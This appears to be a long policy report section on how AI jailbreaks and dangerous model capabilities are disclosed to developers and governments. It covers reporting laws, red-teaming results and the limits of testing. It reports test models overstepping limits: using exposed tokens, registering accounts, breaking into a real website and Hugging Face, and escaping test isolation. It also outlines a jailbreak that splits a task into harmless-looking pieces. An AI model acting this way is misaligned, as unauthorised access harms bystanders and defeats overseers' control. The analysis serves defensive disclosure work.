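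### How researchers disclosed a gap in DNA screening

Biologists have already tried a middle way between publishing a finding in full and keeping it secret. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. A team led by Microsoft researchers discovered that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software often missed (Wittmann et al., *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025).

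Before publishing, the researchers privately told the makers of the screening software and worked with them on patches. The patched tools caught about 97 percent of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function, and the researchers published even though the fix was incomplete. They had designed the proteins on computers but hadn't made any, so they couldn't say how many would have worked.

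The paper explained the problem and gave the overall results but left out the most sensitive data and code. An outside organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to that material. It checks who is asking and why, and applies stricter conditions to more dangerous material. Other scientists can therefore examine the evidence without anyone posting it online.

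This goes further than the biology bounties that AI developers offer. The researchers got public credit and could describe what they had found, and a body that doesn't sell the screening software decides who sees the rest, whereas in a bounty the developer whose safeguard failed decides. The 97 percent figure also shows that a staged disclosure doesn't have to wait for a perfect fix, as long as the people involved agree that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the published details don't make it much worse.

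The procedure would be harder to copy for jailbreaks. The team needed cooperation from a few software makers whose job is to catch dangerous orders, and the finding helped them do it. A jailbreak may affect many AI developers and makes their main product look unsafe, and some of them don't accept such reports at all. There are also far more jailbreaks than papers in *Science*, so a custodian couldn't spend months on each one.

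It could reserve the full procedure for the few that provide serious help with weapons. For the chemist, this would mean publishing the severity, the general class and each developer's repair time, while a custodian outside the industry held her prompts and shared them only with researchers who had a good reason to see them. The custodian would also have to periodically review whether to release each set of prompts, because a method that no longer works on any hosted model may still work on an open-weight copy.

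## Telling governments

Even if every developer fixes the chemist's jailbreak, someone may already have copied the answers, and an open-weight model may still give similar ones. Developers can't do much about either problem, but a government can alert hospitals, ask chemical suppliers to check certain orders more carefully, and investigate people who tried the method. It can act in time only if somebody tells it about the jailbreak during the embargo.

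### What a government can do with a report

A government can warn people without describing the method. On 22 June 2026, ten days after the order against Fable 5, the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) reports that the agencies advised organisations to patch faulty software, upgrade old systems and limit who has access to critical ones. This advice doesn't help attackers, but it is so general that a small company may not know where to start. If the agencies based a warning on a specific finding, they could say what to protect first.

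A government can also compare models. The chemist may have permission to test only one company's chatbot, while a government institute can ask several developers for access and try her method on all of them. That comparison would have been useful in the June dispute over Fable 5. If a developer refuses to act on a serious finding, only a government can order it to withdraw the model.

In the first hours, though, the developer matters more, because it can directly block the method or switch off the model. The chemist should therefore usually report a serious finding to both at once. Telling the government first makes sense if the developer has ignored earlier reports, or if attackers are already using the method and their targets need a warning.

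### Reporting what a model can do

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for telling the US government about dangerous capabilities in advanced models, whether or not a safeguard has failed. Its definition of a dual-use capability comes from a 2023 executive order and covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make CBRN weapons or automating cyberattacks. The same capabilities may also help defenders.

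The proposal, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, adapts the roles in software disclosure.

1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, a testing company it has hired, an independent researcher or a government institute.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary.
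3. The coordinator triages the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest basing the triage on an existing method for software flaws, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws by what the recipient should do about them.
4. Defenders check the finding and respond. They include government agencies, AI companies, and others such as cloud providers and companies that make DNA to order. For serious reports, the coordinator would convene a working group under an agency chosen in advance.

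In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model is much better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws in several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

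O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't use a model that has it. Both conditions are easiest to meet before release, and they tend to become harder to meet over time because training a model with the same abilities costs less each year. A report therefore gives defenders a head start of uncertain length.

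### How a bypass report differs

A bypass report describes how a safeguard failed, so it is useful mainly to the developer, who can repair the safeguard. A capability report is also useful to people who don't control the model, because it covers what people may soon be able to do with AI. A DNA company, for instance, can improve its screening without knowing which prompt produced a dangerous design.

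Capability reports can also be safer to share. The chemist could tell an agency that a model gives novices correct, detailed help with a nerve agent, and leave out the jailbreak prompt and the model's answers. Government testers could check her claim without the prompt if the developer gave them a version of the model without safeguards. Testing a repair would still require the prompt.

For open-weight models, a report on what the model can do may be the only kind that leads to much action. Nobody can patch downloaded copies, but defenders can prepare for those capabilities.

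In practice the two kinds of report overlap, because outsiders often discover a capability through a jailbreak. The Fable 5 case shows why it helps to separate them. Anthropic had already announced what the underlying model could do, so officials needed to learn from Amazon's report whether the public could now do the same with Fable 5.

### Whether the law requires a report

AI developers in the United States briefly had a federal duty to report capabilities. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a 2023 executive order required them to give certain test results to the government, mainly to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues' proposal assumed that such a duty existed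 and could be strengthened.

The main legal duties come from two US states and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers large developers of these models. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how their developers can comply.

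| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by access to stolen model weights or by loss of control; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent emergency, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests, with anonymised annual summaries |
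| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Appears to follow California |
| EU AI Act | An incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
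| EU Code of Practice | The same incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of the model | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | As in the AI Act | As in the AI Act |

None of these incident rules clearly requires a developer to report a serious bypass that has not yet caused harm. If the chemist's method gets correct instructions for making a nerve agent but nobody uses them, there is no death, injury or damage to report. The theft provisions don't cover this either, because a jailbreak uses the model without copying it.

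California requires developers to report one kind of event even if nobody is hurt. The requirement applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The legislature therefore accepted that some warnings should come before harm, but it didn't apply this principle to cases where a user deceives the model.

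A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made a critical failure of technical controls a reportable incident if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could well have met that test. Later amendments largely replaced the bill's list of reportable incidents with California's.

In Europe, the AI Office might also learn of a leak through the Code. Developers that sign it give the office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They agree to update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, as a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might. But the developer decides whether that has happened, and the update may arrive too late to serve as a warning.

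### The June order and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with volunteers from industry. It also created a voluntary programme for government access to models before release, and stated that nothing in that part authorised a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers to require a licence for Fable 5.

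The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. It exists because AI models now find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. The order requires it to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate one another's work, to confirm the flaws, and to help distribute patches.

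All of this concerns flaws in ordinary software. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities", and when the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun accepting reports, it mentioned only cybersecurity vulnerabilities. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA guidance saying that the system processes "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". "AI-enabled" here means that AI helped find the flaw, not that the flaw is in an AI model. If someone uses a jailbroken model to find a hole in hospital software, Gold Eagle can help get the hole patched, but the jailbreak itself appears to be outside its job.

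None of these documents explicitly excludes jailbreaks, and one legal definition might cover them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a federal statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents is arguably a security control. But the legal authority CISA cites covers vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", so the definition would fit a jailbreak for hacking power grids better than one for making nerve agents.

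CISA has also taken a narrow view before. Its *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a voluntary channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook excludes "AI safety topics" such as risks to human life and health, which would include the chemist's finding.

The chemist could still report through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, which accepts reports from FLARE-AI and which Gold Eagle uses to pass the flaws it has confirmed to vendors. However, CERT/CC and CISA are separating their systems. SEI/CERT's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* says that reports for CISA must go through a new platform after 17 November 2026, while people can keep using VINCE to contact CERT/CC. If she uses VINCE after that date, she shouldn't assume that CISA will act on her report.

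Gold Eagle has critics even as a programme for software alone. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it for the 2027 financial year. Handling jailbreaks as well would cost more because the programme would need specialists in chemistry and biology.

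### A standing process for jailbreaks

To fill this gap, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent system for handling reports of individual jailbreaks. For each report, their staff would reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and grade the severity. They would then share the result within the government, help officials choose a proportionate response, and authorise public disclosure in a way that limited the risk.

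In June, the dispute over Amazon's report had no independent judge, and this process could have provided one. Testing might have taken several days, but officials could have asked Anthropic to suspend the model in the meantime without first deciding who was right.

The proposal is weaker on the researcher's rights because it lets the government authorise publication but doesn't set a deadline. The chemist could be released from a developer's NDA and still wait indefinitely for an official's permission. A process modelled on CERT/CC's would set a date after which she could publish at least that she had found a jailbreak, and would require a reason for any extension.

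The government does not appear to have set up anything like the full process as of mid-October 2026, though some parts exist. CAISI tests models, Gold Eagle accepts software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic hasn't said publicly which agency it would notify, and its promise doesn't cover other companies.

The White House formed an AI task force in the autumn, but Geller reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. The omission is surprising if the task force is meant to handle reports, because CISA has long experience of coordinating disclosure. On 14 October, Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had written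 a letter urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Those measures would produce more findings, but someone would still need to decide who should receive them.

### Drastic action on thin evidence

The Fable 5 shutdown is the obvious argument against telling governments. A company might exaggerate a competitor's flaw to cause another shutdown, and a researcher who only wanted a fix might stay silent for fear of causing one.

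CNAS argues that this is a reason to have a formal process, which seems right for honest mistakes. If testers have to reproduce a jailbreak before officials act on it, a false or exaggerated claim is much less likely to succeed. But CNAS acknowledges that its process wouldn't make decisions for the government. Officials could ignore it, as they skipped interagency review in June.

A stronger protection would bar the government from restricting a model because of a reported bypass until government technical staff have given the developer written findings. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as an attack already under way, and any emergency restriction should expire after a few days unless the findings support it. Agencies would then have a reason to test quickly.

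### Why developers might keep fewer records

A company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes down a finding if it could lead to a shutdown. They already have a reason to avoid written records, because plaintiffs could use them in a lawsuit. California's 15-day period also starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company may benefit from not looking very hard. O'Brien and colleagues found further reasons not to report. Companies worry that an agency with poor security will leak their trade secrets or damage their reputations. Finders of all kinds may also face legal trouble, for example if they mishandle classified nuclear information that a model has worked out.

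Vague rules can also lead to over-reporting. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if companies can't tell what they must report, some will report everything to avoid liability, and the coordinator will struggle to find the serious cases. Many of the experts they interviewed said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

Legal protection for reports would give companies less reason to stay silent. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information about cyber threats some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised companies considering Gold Eagle to check whether the Act covered them, and warned that it would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even if renewed, the Act may give little protection to a company that reports a jailbreak that extracts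 chemical instructions, because Congress wrote it for cyber threats.

Legal protection should cover a developer's report to the government, but not its failure to fix the flaw it reported. Otherwise a developer could send a short notice and gain immunity for leaving the flaw open.

A reporting duty would also be harder to evade if it began when an outsider submitted a credible report, because the outsider would have a dated copy and the developer couldn't claim that it never knew. The duty could cover only universal jailbreaks that give substantial help with CBRN weapons or major cyberattacks, and allow the developer a few days to confirm the report before notifying the government. That would exclude nearly all the findings developers receive. The 24-hour emergency rule could still apply to attacks in progress.

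### Other uses of the reports

An agency that receives a report may want to use it for something other than defence. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says bank supervisors may eventually refer to Gold Eagle when they set out how banks should manage vulnerabilities. Supervisors might then use the programme to judge the conduct of a bank that had volunteered information to help others.

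AI developers have a more specific reason to worry, because a capability report could lead to export controls. Under the 2023 order, they sent capability results to the export-control bureau, whose head defended the Fable 5 letter before Congress. O'Brien and colleagues list new export controls among the ways a government might respond to a capability report. Such controls may sometimes be justified, but a developer that expects them will be careful about what it reports.

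The CNAS process raises a different concern because the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting US systems. A working jailbreak, or a model's newly discovered hacking ability, could be useful for spying. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States could give other countries credible signals that it doesn't intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon. Outsiders would find it difficult to verify that intention, and foreign researchers might reasonably doubt it.

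The best reply is to limit both what agencies receive and how they may use it. A civilian body such as CISA or CERT/CC could keep the prompts and tell other agencies only the capability, the severity and which models are affected. Congress could forbid recipients to use a report for routine supervision or intelligence collection, but let them act on a serious danger. In discussing Gold Eagle, the Congressional Research Service raises the risk that a federal store of sensitive model details will attract attackers. Keeping fewer copies of the prompts would also reduce that risk.

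Trust in agencies will probably depend on how they handle the first few reports. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* likewise says that the success of the clearinghouse for software flaws depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. The best-known jailbreak report ended in a shutdown, so an agency that wants more reports may have to promise in writing how it will handle the next one.

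## Testing before release

The chemist found her jailbreak on a chatbot that was already public. If testers had found it before launch, the developer could have fixed it without an embargo, because no customers would have had access yet. Many developers now let government institutes, contractors and bounty hunters attack a model before release. A serious finding at that stage delays the release, which disrupts customers much less than losing a model they already depend on, as Fable 5's customers did in June.

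Testing before release is the only chance to fix a leak in every copy of an open-weight model. Testers are also most likely to find leaks in open-weight models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI reported that these models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Two measurements

Testers first measure what the model can do without its safeguards, which shows how serious a leak could be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives results for Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. In one test, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4 percent of 250 trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

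UK AISI ran an early version of the same model in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. The model took over one company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. In a similar network with basic defences, it got no further than step 21 of 23, and it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. Nobody was responding to the attacks in these ranges, so the results may overstate what the model could do against a real company.

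Fable 5 itself would have been useless for this measurement. On another hacking benchmark, its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs.

The second measurement is how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Testers receive the model with its safeguards in place and a list of forbidden tasks. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system, so if a tester failed, it was probably because the safeguards had worked and not because the task was too hard for the model.

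A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the work it agrees to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to check for this. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0 percent of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely affected the quality of the work. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10 percent at first and zero after OpenAI strengthened them.

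### What testers need

Testers need enough time with the version the public will get. UK AISI had only a short window with the final safeguards for Fable 5, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Most of Anthropic's contractors attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems were not identical, because one layer of the defence has to be trained separately for each model.

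Testers can find more in that time if they know how the defences work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let testers read the reasoning of the model that judges suspicious conversations and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. UK AISI also received the exact wording of the policy. Criminals would have none of this information, so they would probably need longer than the testers did.

Other tests gave participants fewer ways to attack the model than a criminal would have. In the Fable 5 bug bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, participants couldn't reach the model through the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its reasons for limited confidence in the results.

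Finally, testers need the right to publish. Much of what the public knows about UK AISI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 comes from statements printed in the developers' own system cards. Both companies deserve credit for printing unflattering results, but a tester whose findings appear only there depends on the developer to include them. The Fable 5 card also includes an anonymous outside tester, which rated the safeguards the most robust it had tested. Because the tester is unnamed, readers can't ask it how it reached that view.

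### The results so far

| System tested | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | 6 hours | Universal cyber jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
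| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, June 2026 | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Several rounds, often hours for each jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Trajectory Labs, a contractor | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak |

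CNAS, which quotes Anthropic's figures, describes the January result as the first time the company's defences got through such testing with no universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from that month, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the company's system, in addition to human testers supported by the bug bounty platform HackerOne.

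CNAS also notes that a stronger attack technique appeared the following month. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found for GPT-5.5 in April worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks.

GPT-5.6 did no better in this respect. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, including some that let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI's own figures show that, on a set of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6 percent of the cyber ones.

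UK AISI warned against comparing its times, so the table does not establish that Anthropic is ahead. UK AISI's testers had to adapt their methods to test Fable 5 on long tasks, and they saw more of OpenAI's defences than most attackers will.

Almost all of these figures concern hacking, so they are little guide to how the chemist's method would have fared. Davies gave some figures for biology in December 2025. Getting past safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Differences in general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

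### How Anthropic could report no universal jailbreak

On 12 June, while disputing the government's order, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and that none had yet found a universal jailbreak. But in the system card Anthropic had published three days earlier, UK AISI said that its testers developed a jailbreak within a few hours.

The two statements are consistent only because of how Anthropic defines "universal". In the card, a universal jailbreak is one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and many of those tasks were long and ended in a working attack. UK AISI's jailbreak got answers to single questions and, once extended, some steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably complete long tasks. UK AISI was still modifying the method and thought it might yet succeed.

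The same jailbreak might well have counted as universal in biology, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties require only answers to a set of questions. A stricter definition is reasonable for cyberattacks, since an attacker gains more from a model that carries out the whole attack than from one that answers questions about it.

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It didn't mention that government experts had got partway to a universal jailbreak within days and were still working on it, which officials would have wanted to know. In the card, Anthropic had written that it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they did depends on whether the experts' partial success counts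 as a breach.

The wording changed again in September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This claim is weaker than it may appear, because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is both universal and easy for attackers to obtain. A universal method known only to a government laboratory might not qualify as critical.

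Trajectory Labs, a contractor, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and couldn't produce a complete exploit with the model alone. In four sessions, its testers got an exploit by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model do the critical steps. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't report testing this. The card's section on the robustness of cyber safeguards covers tests by Anthropic and three contractors, but gives no result from UK AISI.

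### What a clean result is worth

Testing estimates how much work an attacker would need. It can't prove that there is nothing to find. Suppose that testers come across universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate. If that rate were one for every 567 hours of work, testers would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours:

e^(−1,700/567) ≈ 0.05

Anthropic's January result therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate higher than about one per 570 hours. That is a respectable result, but it applies only to similar testers doing similar work. The testers in January averaged almost two attempts a minute, which suggests that many attempts were quick variations on one idea. A few specialists with a new technique may achieve more than a large group of testers in far less time.

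Test results can depend heavily on the choice of attack. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI searched with public techniques and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI often found one within hours. UK AISI had inside knowledge and better techniques, and OpenAI may have improved the safeguards before FAR.AI tested them. Even so, anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have badly underestimated what an expert could do.

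The public also has far more time than the testers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people could use a model and one in 100,000 of them spent an hour trying to break it on the first day, they would put in 2,000 hours that day, more than all the testing behind the January result. Only one of them has to succeed, because others can easily copy a jailbreak that took weeks to find.

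Testers also look mainly for what the developer asks them to find. Anthropic's tasks for Fable 5 concentrated on serious attacks, while Amazon's researchers mostly got the model to identify known, minor flaws. Before the launch, one contractor, ALICE, came close to the same finding. It couldn't complete any of its assigned tasks, but it noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. The card doesn't specify which requests these were, so ALICE may not have seen the same weakness. But because its assignment was to complete the tasks, the inconsistency would have seemed minor when the safeguards had otherwise succeeded, even though a finding about borderline requests led to the model being taken offline a few days later.

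Testing is still useful despite these limits. A model that resists experts for two days is much safer than one that gives way in ten minutes, because most would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience. The delay also gives monitoring more time to catch those who try. But a developer that reports finding "no universal jailbreak" should state who tried, for how long and with what access, because the result means little without those details.

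### The same repairs, with fewer people involved

A tester who finds a jailbreak before release reports it to the developer, which reproduces it, fixes it and asks for a retest. The same steps would follow the chemist's email, so testing before release still needs the repair process described earlier. Its advantages are that the developer already knows and trusts the tester, has agreed in advance on what counts as a finding, and can fix the flaw before customers use the model.

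Fixes can also be unverified or incomplete. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. OpenAI launched the model even though UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

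That choice may have been defensible. OpenAI argues that models like GPT-5.6 are currently better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, so defenders gain from broad access. If every developer had to wait until UK AISI found no weaknesses, there might be no launches. But a known, recurring weakness is a strong reason to have a good channel for reports after launch, when people outside the testing programme will find the next variant.

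Developers publish little about how quickly they deal with testers' findings. The clearest example from the 2025 work with CAISI and UK AISI is still OpenAI's one-day repair of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI and Anthropic describe improvements for most of the safeguard weaknesses that the two institutes reported to them that year, but don't give dates. For GPT-5.6, four private testing organisations got access on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it had mitigated all their findings before the launch. It published the system card on 9 July, so no fix can have taken much more than five weeks. This is within CERT/CC's 45 days, although OpenAI doesn't report how well each fix held up against new variants.

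Testing can also make later disclosure easier. A tester who has already measured what the unguarded model can do has part of the information needed to grade a jailbreak. In June, UK AISI had already tested Mythos 5's abilities on its ranges and was attacking Fable 5's safeguards. If asked, it would have been well placed to judge whether Amazon's method gave access to those abilities.

### Tests that reached real systems

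To learn what a model can do, testers have to switch off its safeguards and give it something realistic to attack. Such tests went wrong several times in July 2026. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two of these cases.

On 25 July, UK AISI started a test in which models had to break into three simulated networks. It gave them live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the classifiers. Over the next few days it recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another model had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services, and tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The server didn't work as intended, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. UK AISI had told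 the models which systems were off limits but not how they could use the internet, and it considers that omission a possible cause.

In the second case, a contractor called Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, found login details there and used them. As of early August, Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

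In a separate case that month, OpenAI's models had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It later said that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would carry out an independent review.

The website's owner wasn't involved in any test, and like the potential victims of a jailbreak, he couldn't have protected himself by reading an advisory about the model. The episode also raised a disclosure problem. UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained it within about an hour. According to OpenAI, UK AISI didn't tell the company until 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day.

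OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident. Tighter isolation should help, but it can break existing tasks. When Anthropic improved the isolation of its own automated test, it had to remove two tasks that stopped working, and it added seven others. Isolation can also fail. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

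Testers could reduce the risk by testing a model's safeguards separately from what it can do over many steps. Attacking the safeguards usually doesn't require a live target, and often doesn't require internet access. Only the multi-step tests require a realistic network, and they need the strictest isolation.

### Who decides what gets tested

In the United States, testing before release remains largely voluntary, even under the executive order of 2 June. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government as one of the conditions for Fable 5's return after its shutdown. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes the company's promise of "new pre-release testing" with the government. Such an arrangement binds only one company and may depend on who holds office.

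Developers choose most of their testers. OpenAI says that long relationships help because testers who return for each launch already understand its policies and systems. New testers would spend much of a short testing window learning them. But a contractor that wants to be invited back has a reason not to embarrass its client, and testers who always use the same methods may keep missing the same flaws. A sensible mix would include some newcomers each time and at least one tester whose income doesn't depend on the developer.

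In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of short testing windows by starting work while a model is still in training instead of a few days before launch. They could also see which fixes the developer had tried and rejected, and whether a report from someone like the chemist had reached the right team. But working inside a company wouldn't by itself make tests safer, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own evaluation.

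The value of the pledges depends on terms that are easy to leave vague. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss is in much the same position as a contractor. To be more independent, evaluators would need to choose their own tests, keep testing until they were satisfied, and publish their conclusions without the company's permission, after a delay for fixes if necessary. They would also need someone to report to if the company released a model over their objections. A developer that accepted these terms would give up control over what the public learns about its safeguards, control it keeps under most of the testing arrangements described so far.

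## Restricting access and removing dangerous knowledge

Testing won't find every jailbreak, so developers also try to limit what a jailbreak can expose. They can offer a model's most dangerous abilities only to people they have vetted, or try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. If the chemist's chatbot had not learned about nerve agents, her method would not have produced anything worth reporting.

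### Who gets the less restricted version

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

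Mythos Preview had no public version for outsiders to jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives their scores on a test of scientific research as 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos, so the safeguards barely reduce the public model's performance on that kind of work. But anyone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards gets Mythos's abilities without applying for access.

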